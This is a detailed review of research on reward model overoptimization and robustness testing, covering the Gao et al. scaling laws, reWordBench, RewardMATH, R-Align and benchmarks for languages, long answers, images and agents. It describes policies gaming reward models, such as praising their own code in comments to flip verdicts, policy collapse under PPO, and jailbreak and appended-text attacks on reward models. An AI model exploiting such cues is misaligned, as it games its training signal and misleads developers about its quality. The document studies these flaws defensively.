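Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how far a developer can optimize a policy against a reward model before the policy's quality falls. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as the gold reward. They collected 100,000 comparisons between pairs of the policy's answers, labeling the answer with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each small reward model, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

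The gold reward first rose and then fell. The team described both curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here the gold reward is zero at the start, α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. This β is different from the coefficient that sets the strength of the KL penalty. Both α and β depend on the reward model and the optimization method. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

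The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it at N up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data they had already seen.

### Finding the peak

The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope is zero. Multiplying out gives αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β, with a gold reward of α² / 4β

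The gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The gold reward returns to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

To locate N on the best-of-N curve, a developer needs the KL divergence. The formula that Wen and colleagues used for it follows from a short calculation. Rank all the answers the policy could give by score, and let u be the share that score lower than the selected answer. For a random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Picking the best of N multiplies the probability density at u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers:

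KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/N for the best of N. For N = 16, the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), and d is about 1.35. If some answers have the same score, the true divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound.

The table below applies the curve to two invented reward models. Both have α = 1, but β is 0.2 for the better one and 0.5 for the worse one.

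| N | KL in nats | d | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −1.84 |

With the better reward model, quality peaks at N of about 1,400, so a best-of-16 test would show only the gains and miss the later decline. This is another reason good best-of-16 results, like those used to validate RewardBench 2, may not carry over to a long PPO run. With the worse reward model, quality peaks at N of about 6, so testing several values of N would reveal the decline with little compute.

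### What affected the peak

Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

A larger policy did not overoptimize more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, perhaps because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

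Gao and colleagues also found that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a given divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimization under the two methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the reward model's own score, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

In their setup, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Policies with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same distance from the starting model, so the penalty only determined how far training went. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they used no KL penalty in their other PPO runs.

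They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If that held generally, a fixed test would be enough to choose a reward model. But their reward models shared an architecture and were trained on the same kind of answers, labeled by the same gold reward. Public reward models differ in all these respects, so two with the same accuracy could more easily have different faults.

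### Later work on the curves

The experiment is now a historical reference point, because its models belong to the GPT-3 generation and its gold reward came from another reward model. The finding that the gold reward rises and then falls during optimization has held up better than the exact formulas.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their formula for best-of-N, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning one, so the data did not favor either formula.

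The paper also tested a length correction in the training objective as a remedy for length bias. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models restricted to a smaller KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the answers' gold rewards as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and prove a limit on how much any policy can gain:

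gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part of the limit reflects how much selecting from random draws can gain. For best-of-16, this part is √(2 × 1.84), or 1.92 standard deviations, while a perfect reward model would gain about 1.77. The M part applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide the policy with no information about the rest.

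The formula suggests that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used each smaller model to select from N answers per prompt, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. A curve in log M fit practically as well, explaining 99.0%, and fit slightly better than the √(log M) curve when the labels were noisy.

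The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so greater prompt variety may explain part of the gain. The team left policy training and human labels to future work. They also located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

Robustness tests check a reward model for faults without optimizing a policy against it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural variation, such as typos or paraphrases by a language model. The rest target code, math or safety.

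The team tested seven scalar and three generative reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for two scalar models and one generative model, Skywork-Critic-70B. Accuracy before the changes varies because each change applies to a different subset of RewardBench.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-70B |
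|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Formats of the two math answers swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
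| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| The other program pasted in after the end | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

Swapping the answer formats in RewardBench's math pairs tests whether a reward model relies on the boxed-answer clue. The accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model fell by 22 points. It would have fallen close to zero if the model had judged by format alone, so the model used the clue alongside some ability to judge solutions. InternLM2-20B's accuracy did not fall on this test, but it fell from 87% to 32% on safety pairs when the prompt included a well-known jailbreak, a text written to stop a language model from refusing. Robustness to one change is therefore weak evidence of robustness to another.

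Adding the comment "# bad" to both programs had little effect, but using comments to label the correct program bad and the wrong one good reversed most of the 8-billion-parameter model's choices. A policy trained with that reward model could probably raise its score just by praising its own code in comments.

The scalar model that was most accurate on the original items lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Even when two answers kept the same order, their scores often shifted considerably, which can matter in PPO.

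Some of these tests are harsher than anything in normal use. One encodes the prompt in a simple cipher, and another replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, which few policies will start using. The paraphrases are more relevant to training but harder to interpret. Llama 3 70B rewrote both answers, which removes differences in style that may have revealed the chosen answer, but may also have removed the small error that made the other answer worse. The team checked the rewritten texts only on a small scale, so part of the 8-to-16-point loss in the table may come from items that the rewriting damaged.

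### Training for robustness

Wu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's ratings and added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The penalty for differences covered only paraphrases, but the reward model also became more robust to most of the other changes:

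| RewardBench section | Original items, standard model | Original items, robust model | Altered items, standard model | Altered items, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The robust model scored lower on the original items in every section, so a developer choosing by RewardBench would have rejected it. But in best-of-64, a language model judge preferred the robust model's selections to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. A policy fine-tuned on the robust model's selections had a smaller advantage. When the team compared only answers of nearly equal length, the win rate was 57% to 58% for best-of-64 and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. These comparisons used at most about 250 pairs, so 52% is indistinguishable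 from a tie. The team did not test the reward model in PPO, where shortcuts do the most damage.

Other papers, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), have since used the benchmark to compare robust training methods. Such comparisons also need to test whether a reward model can tell good answers from bad ones, because a model that gave every answer the same score would be stable but useless. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) therefore sets several requirements for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rephrasing should leave the score unchanged, but an invented step should lower it sharply. The score should also stay within bounds when someone appends text designed to raise it, and a policy trained to raise the score should answer correctly more often.

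### RewardMATH: nine wrong solutions instead of one

RewardMATH takes a different approach to the clues in RewardBench's math pairs. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built it on the idea that a reward model can score a correct solution above a single wrong one for the wrong reason. The paper's project page warns against hasty generalization from too few cases.

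*AceMath* (2024), a report on math-focused language models, reports that the human-written correct solutions in RewardBench tend to be shorter and less detailed than the wrong ones, so a reward model can tell them apart by style. RewardMATH combines a GPT-4 rewrite of the correct solution with nine wrong solutions from various models, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. Most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, while scores on RewardBench's math pairs exceeded 95%.

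The new format accounts for part of this difference, since random guessing scores 50% with two solutions but only 10% with ten. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 95% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 77% with ten solutions. The rest of the fall, from 77% to 30%, would then come from the solutions, either because the style clue is gone or because the new mistakes are harder to spot. By the same calculation, a RewardMATH score of 30% corresponds to about 73% accuracy on pairs, which is mediocre but well above chance.

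A high RewardMATH score may reflect mathematical skill as much as resistance to shortcuts. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their ability to solve MATH test problems and their RewardMATH scores. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight models (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.97), but some connection is plausible because a model that can solve a problem can compare each solution with its own.

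The RewardMATH team reports that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with the results of optimized policies and help estimate overoptimization, while scores on the older benchmark show almost no correlation. These findings come from the benchmark's own builders and concern only mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) later examined reward model evaluation more generally.

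### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so a tester can look for shortcuts in them. *R-Align*, a paper from February 2026 by researchers at StepFun and two Chinese universities, gives an example in which a user describes freezing during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points. The other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety and tells the user to practice more. The reward model correctly prefers the first answer, but for its bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model might learn to use bullet points and ignore the user's feelings.

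The paper's two measures add a check on the reasons to ordinary accuracy on pairs. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons miss the decisive difference between the answers. The fidelity score is the share of all test items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Harm-aware accuracy excuses some wrong rankings, whereas fidelity discounts some right ones. The two generative reward models behind the paper's diverging training runs, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were nearly equal in accuracy but far apart in fidelity:

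| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Fidelity, RRM-32B | Fidelity, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 30.6% | 44.5% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% | 24.5% | 41.1% |

The RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable with the benchmark's normal scores because the team split each four-answer item into three pairs and left out the Ties domain. By the bell-curve calculation, 88% accuracy on pairs corresponds to roughly 75% on four-answer items.

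Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the reward model for training a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer and returned +1 if it preferred the policy's and −1 otherwise. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Growing length is unlikely to explain the collapse, because an answer automatically received −1 if it was longer than the reference by more than a set margin, from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones. The paper doesn't identify the cue that the policy exploited instead. A length penalty blocks one shortcut, which may be why so many training systems use such a penalty, but the policy can still learn others.

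### Rewarding the reasons

The team then trained its own generative reward models in two ways. The ordinary method rewarded a correct verdict. The new method, R-Align, rewarded a verdict only if it was correct and a second language model confirmed that the reasons matched a reference explanation. These are the results on HelpSteer3 and the average scores of the trained policies on eight tests:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average |
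|---|---|---|---|
| *None (untrained policy)* | – | – | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training the 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone raised its accuracy but lowered its fidelity, because spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding only correct verdicts can therefore make a reward model more accurate while the reasons it gives get worse.

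With RRM-32B included, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the policies' averages, and fidelity had a correlation of 0.947. The correlations were similar on RewardBench 2 (0.382 for accuracy and 0.924 for fidelity) and PPE (0.220 for accuracy and 0.963 for fidelity).

### How well fidelity predicts training

The difference between the correlations for accuracy (0.366) and fidelity (0.947) is uncertain because they are based on only seven reward models. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity.

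Much of the difference also comes from the one collapsed policy. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity on HelpSteer3, 0.66 and 0.81 on RewardBench 2, and 0.65 and 0.92 on PPE. Fidelity still does better on all three, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Avoiding a collapse may matter more to a developer than ranking the successful runs. Fidelity did flag RRM-32B, but we can't tell from one collapse how reliably it would flag others.

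Among the four reward models not trained with R-Align, the one with higher fidelity on HelpSteer3 produced the worse policy at both model sizes. Training on verdicts slightly raised the fidelity of the 8-billion-parameter model, but the resulting policy was 0.5 points worse. It lowered the fidelity of the 14-billion-parameter model, but the resulting policy was 0.3 points better. These differences may be ordinary variation between runs. If so, most of the evidence that fidelity predicts policy quality comes from the collapse and from the two R-Align models, which the team had trained to do well on almost the same measure.

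R-Align may also work for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the reference explanations in the training data. The R-Align models learned from these explanations, while the models trained on verdicts did not, and this alone may have made the R-Align models better judges. The researchers could have tested this by training another reward model to imitate Gemini's explanations without checking whether the model's reasons matched Gemini's.

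Shared preferences between models could also have raised the policy's average score. The best policy's entire gain came from three tests of general conversation and open-ended requests, while its scores on the five tests of mathematics, science, code and precise instructions all fell slightly. At least one of the three, Arena Hard, uses a language model to judge the answers, and that model may favor the same kinds of answers as Gemini.

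### Whose reasons count as right?

Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the benchmark's reference explanations, then judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. It had the lowest rates of spurious correctness itself, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and 1.6% on PPE. That could be partly because it agreed with itself, since its accuracy on PPE was just 62.7%, below that of the much smaller Qwen3-14B. But the measure doesn't only reward resemblance to Gemini, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had low rates on HelpSteer3 when they reasoned before answering, at 11.7% and 12.5%.

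The reference explanations have a firmer basis on HelpSteer3 than on the other two benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the comments of three human annotators. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it was given only which answer was supposed to be better and had to explain why, so it would have defended a mistaken vote just as it would a sound one. Its instructions were also to cite minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference, so a reward model could sometimes pass by citing the kind of cue the test is meant to catch.

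To validate the system, the team asked people to repeat the matching step on 53 HelpSteer3 items for which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.904 against theirs, where 1 would mean agreement on every item. This supports the matching step for one reward model and one benchmark. The annotators took the reference explanations as given, so the validation doesn't show whether those explanations were correct. The team acknowledges that a verdict can have several valid reasons and that strict matching could penalize a good one. They consider this a minor problem in practice because the strongest models rarely fail the matching step.

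The reason a reward model writes may also not be what caused its verdict. A model could prefer an answer for its bullet points, write convincingly about empathy, and still score well on fidelity. It could also react to the right difference and then write a clumsy reason about formatting. Testing the cause requires changing the answers, for example by moving the bullet points from the sympathetic answer to the clinical one to see whether the verdict changes. reWordBench does this for math formats and code comments, but testers have to suspect a cue before they can test it. Reading the written reasons can suggest cues that nobody had thought to test.

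## Languages, long documents, images and agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from fairly short text answers, usually in English. Reward models also have to judge answers in other languages, long reports, descriptions of images, and the actions of agents that operate a computer. Benchmarks exist for all of these, but many of their labels come from language models, and very few of the benchmarks have been compared with trained policies.

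### Translated preference pairs

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench's pairs into 23 languages. They removed pairs with several translation errors or ideas too specific to English, which left 2,869 per language. Every language has the same pairs, so a drop in accuracy must come from the language or the translation.

GPT-4 Turbo, used as a prompted judge, had the highest average at 83.5%, and its scores varied little across languages, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The best scalar reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, averaged 76.2% but ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Prompted judges scored about 3 points lower on average than they did in English, while scalar and DPO-trained models scored more than 8 points lower. English scores correlated at 0.92 with the multilingual averages, so an English ranking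 is a reasonable first guide, but a developer working in Hebrew would need to check the Hebrew scores too.

The translated pairs keep RewardBench's flaws. Half are reasoning pairs, and translating a math solution doesn't remove the formatting that reveals which solution is correct. Code also changes little in translation. This may partly explain why accuracy among the top ten models fell by only 2.3 points on reasoning, compared with about 6 points in each of the other sections.

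Native speakers checked a sample of the labels in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. They agreed with 80% to 87% of them at first, and with 94% to 98% after the team refined the data. Where they disagreed, these annotators had often preferred an answer that helped with a harmful request over a refusal. The team discussed the disagreements with them and then updated labels, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

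A separate section on translation uses ratings from human translators. GPT-4o picked the better translation in 98% of the easy English-to-Chinese pairs but only 61% of the hard English-to-German pairs, where the two translations had similar ratings. Each group has 100 pairs, so the margin of error on the 61% figure is about ±10 points.

The benchmark doesn't test cultural preferences, and its prompts still come from English speakers. Gureja and colleagues add that they don't know whether a high score leads to better results on multilingual tasks after training.

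### Long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers question answering, retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Its chosen answers average about 3,200 tokens. A rule-based check labels the mathematics. For the other tasks, GPT-4o writes criteria for each prompt and scores the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirms that the chosen answer beats three rejected ones.

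In the question-answering part, chosen answers average 1,463 tokens and rejected ones 1,013, so a reward model could raise its score by preferring the longer text. Huang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that detail is a merit in long answers, but that doesn't show how much of a score comes from this preference. A length-only baseline like the one in PPE would help to measure it.

A 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had the three highest scores, between 74.4% and 74.9%, with a margin of error of about ±2 points. The Skywork result needs caution because that model and a related Skywork model scored 86% to 88% on question answering, where no other listed model reached 62%, yet both scored below every other listed model on retrieved documents. The published table may contain an error.

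Prompted judges did much worse when they had to rate each answer separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it saw all the answers and picked the best, but 40.8% when it rated each one separately. Tied ratings were common, as on RewardBench 2, but here a tie counts as a failure. Many training systems score answers one at a time, so the lower figure may be more relevant to them.

The team also tested whether the position of an error matters. Gemini 2.5 responded to 100 prompts with answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team then inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer, and similar but correct or harmless statements at the same places in a second copy. They made one insertion per 1,000 tokens, so the density of errors was the same in long and short answers.

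GPT-4o's accuracy fell as answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. A scalar Skywork model was less affected by length but was most accurate on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the preference pairs used to train scalar models differ mainly in their later parts. A policy trained with such a reward model would get little reward for correcting mistakes early in a report. The test covers only one model of each type, so the results may not hold for other scalar or generative models.

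### Long inputs and retrieved documents

A reward model may also have to read a long document to judge a short answer about it. *LongRM* (2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, which gives the reward model a question, a long context and two to four answers. The model has to choose the better answer or rank them all, and explain its decision. The questions come from existing datasets that include reference answers.

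In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents and a language model answers from them. A fluent answer can be wrong because the documents don't support it, or because it relies on the wrong one. RAG-RewardBench, from 2024, tests reward models on RAG answers, using language models to label the preferences. Huang and colleagues took prompts from it for the retrieval part of their own benchmark, keeping only those that called for long answers. The best score on that part was 77.5%, from a 70-billion-parameter reward model built for the RewardBench 2 project. GPT-4o scored 59.6%.

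No study has linked long-answer or retrieval scores to the quality of a trained policy. Huang and colleagues chose the one-against-three format because earlier work had found a gap between benchmark scores and practical results, but using that format isn't enough to show that they have closed the gap.

### Images

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images. Of these, 749 test for hallucination (claims about things that aren't in the picture), 318 test reasoning, and 183 respond to general requests.

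To find hard pairs for hallucination and general requests, the team had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times and kept only the pairs that every model got wrong at least twice. People checked the remaining 3,785 pairs and kept 932. For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o drafted the labels and people reviewed them.

This selection explains some very low scores. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used to pick the pairs, chose correctly in only 28.3% of all pairs, far worse than guessing. GPT-4o scored 65.8%. Gemini models exceeded 95% on randomly sampled pairs of the same types, so the benchmark measures how judges handle difficult cases, not how often they fail in normal use.

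The difficulty filter also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that models are worse at basic perception than at reasoning. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 67.9% of pairs about whether an object was present, while the average error on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But only the perception and general pairs had been filtered for difficulty using the small models, so the two error rates aren't comparable.

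To check whether benchmark accuracy is linked to practical use, the team had six judges select the best of eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. Benchmark accuracy correlated with the improvement from this selection at 0.91 for one policy and 0.95 for another. With only six judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.91 correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some of the benchmark's reasoning questions also came from MMMU-Pro, which probably raises these correlations. The team did not train a policy.

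In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the benchmark rank of their scalar reward models did not predict which would choose best among 16 answers. They left a vision-language model unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer to prefer an original caption to an altered one, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. Two layers trained on different halves of the altered captions scored about the same on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

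They then retrained the scoring layer on the policy's own answers, labeled by inexpensive automatic checks. The new reward model scored lower on every benchmark, yet its selections reduced caption hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. The two papers may not contradict each other, because Li, Wei and colleagues compared judges of very different ability, while Li, Fan and colleagues compared similar models trained on different examples.

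Scores have risen since 2024. According to *Learning What Matters* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-VL-Reward reached 73.0% on VL-RewardBench. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) provides a larger set of 5,211 expert-labeled pairs, on which the best judges scored 72% at release. The newer MMRB2 also covers generated and edited images, and *MJ1* (2026) reports 77.0% for its own judge, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

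A model with a high average score can still have a serious weakness. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average of the listed models on an image-editing benchmark, at 74.3%. It scored 83.2% on awareness of the user's instructions but only 44.6% on visual quality, where one configuration of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.8%.

### Scoring steps instead of answers

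A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so training can discourage a faulty step without discouraging the sound ones before it. A single score for a 20-step solution doesn't show where it went wrong. Testing a process reward model requires a label for every step, which developers can get in several ways.

People can mark each step, but this is slow and often requires expertise. To save labor, developers can have a language model finish the solution many times from each step. If seven of eight continuations from step 4 reach the right answer, but only one of eight from step 5 does, step 5 probably contains a mistake. The estimate can be wrong, because a model may recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. Developers can also ask a stronger model to label the steps.

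VLRMBench is a benchmark for reasoning about images. According to Wu, a model annotates the data and people verify the annotations. The benchmark tests judgments of individual steps and whole outcomes, as well as written critiques of errors. Another benchmark, SVIP, turns a line of reasoning into a runnable program, then automatically labels each step for relevance, logic and object attributes. This avoids much of the human work, but suits only reasoning that a program can represent.

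### Why agents are the hardest case

An agent booking a trip might select the wrong date on its third action and not discover the mistake until its fortieth. A judge that sees only the failed booking can't tell which action caused it, and one that sees only the third action may not know which date the user wanted. The record may also contain dozens of screenshots, and several routes may lead to an acceptable result. Yang and colleagues note that direct human evaluation also gets more expensive as these interactions grow longer.

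AgentRewardBench (2025) addresses the shortage of human labels by providing expert-reviewed records of web agents' actions. It can show whether a judge correctly classifies a finished record as a success or failure, but a judge also has to provide useful rewards while a policy is learning.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests both the reward model's judgments and the policies it helps to train. The agents work on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, and ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks. Process accuracy measures how well the reward model judges individual steps, and outcome accuracy measures how well its step scores predict whether the attempt succeeds.

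| Task set | Process accuracy, before training | Process accuracy, after | Outcome accuracy, before | Outcome accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 86.0% | 91.3% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| ALFWorld | 47.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% | 62.5% |

On OSWorld, the reward model judged most steps correctly but was much worse at predicting whether the attempt would succeed. At 86% accuracy, it would misjudge an average of seven steps in a 50-step attempt, and one missed mistake can decide the outcome. A reasonable step can also fail to bring the task closer to completion.

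Programs check the outcomes, but the step labels come from majority votes by a stronger language model. Process accuracy therefore measures agreement with that model, and no human judgment confirms the 91.3%.

The reward for a step combines both kinds of evidence:

step reward = outcome + average of the reward model's verdicts on the step

The outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and each of three verdicts on a step is +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. If two verdicts are +1 and one is −1, the average is 1/3. Adding this to the outcome gives the step a reward of 1.33 in a successful attempt and −0.67 in a failed one. Training then compares that reward with the rewards of steps at the same position in other attempts at the task.

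The reward model's own reward for each verdict is the same step reward multiplied by the verdict. In the failed attempt, the two approving verdicts therefore receive −0.67 each and the disapproving one receives +0.67. This teaches the reward model to predict failure, but can also teach it to reject a sound step because something else went wrong later. Such errors may average out over many attempts. Giving more weight to the verdicts in the reward model's training raised process accuracy on ALFWorld from 55.5% to 57.4% but lowered outcome accuracy from 62.4% to 60.2%.

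Updating the reward model during training, rather than keeping it fixed, raised the policy's success rate on OSWorld slightly, from 48.3% to 49.6%, a difference of three tasks out of 230. The gain on ALFWorld was larger, from 51.1% to 55.6%. Success rose further when the system also adjusted the difficulty of the training tasks, but that gain can't be credited to the reward model alone.

In another experiment, a policy trained on step scores from the improved reward model did better than one trained on outcome checks. This could matter for computer tasks, because people usually have to write a program to check each one. However, the reward model had learned from those checks, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without them.

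Research on robots shows that a weak reward model can still be useful if developers limit its influence. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge possible actions from computer-generated videos of their likely results. It ranked pairs correctly only 57.8% of the time. The team used it to replace some of the examples that a robot policy learned to imitate, but only when the predicted improvement was large enough and a second model estimated a low risk that the score was too high. The policy succeeded in 76.3% of simulated trials, compared with 73.3% without replacements. Without the second model's check, it succeeded in 74.8%. These are averages over three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

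The last column of the table below covers only comparisons with trained policies.

| Domain | Benchmark or test | Source of labels | Known training validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | M-RewardBench | RewardBench's labels, with human checks in three languages | No |
| Long answers | Long-form RewardBench | Language models; rules for mathematics | No |
| Retrieved documents | RAG-RewardBench | Language models | No |
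| Images | VL-RewardBench | Existing labels and GPT-4o, checked by people | No; best-of-8 only |
| Images | Multimodal RewardBench | Experts | No |
| Reasoning steps | VLRMBench | A model, checked by people | No |
| Web agents | AgentRewardBench | Experts | No |
| Computer and game agents | *RLAnything* | A stronger model for steps; programs for outcomes | Yes, but few reward models |
| Robots | *Trusting Imagined Futures* | Simulator measurements | Yes, for choosing examples to imitate |

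## Choosing and checking a reward model in post-training

A developer has to pick a reward model even though no benchmark reliably predicts the policy it will train. Some steps of a sensible procedure have good evidence behind them, while others are only reasonable:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shortlist by benchmark for best-of-N | Strong: 113 reward models, one policy |
| For reinforcement learning, rebuild a top model's recipe on one's own policy | Moderate: 17 PPO runs, one policy |
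| Compare candidates on one's own prompts | Moderate |
| Use the policy's own answers in that comparison | Mixed |
| Run a short pilot for each finalist | Catches early failures, but can miss late ones |
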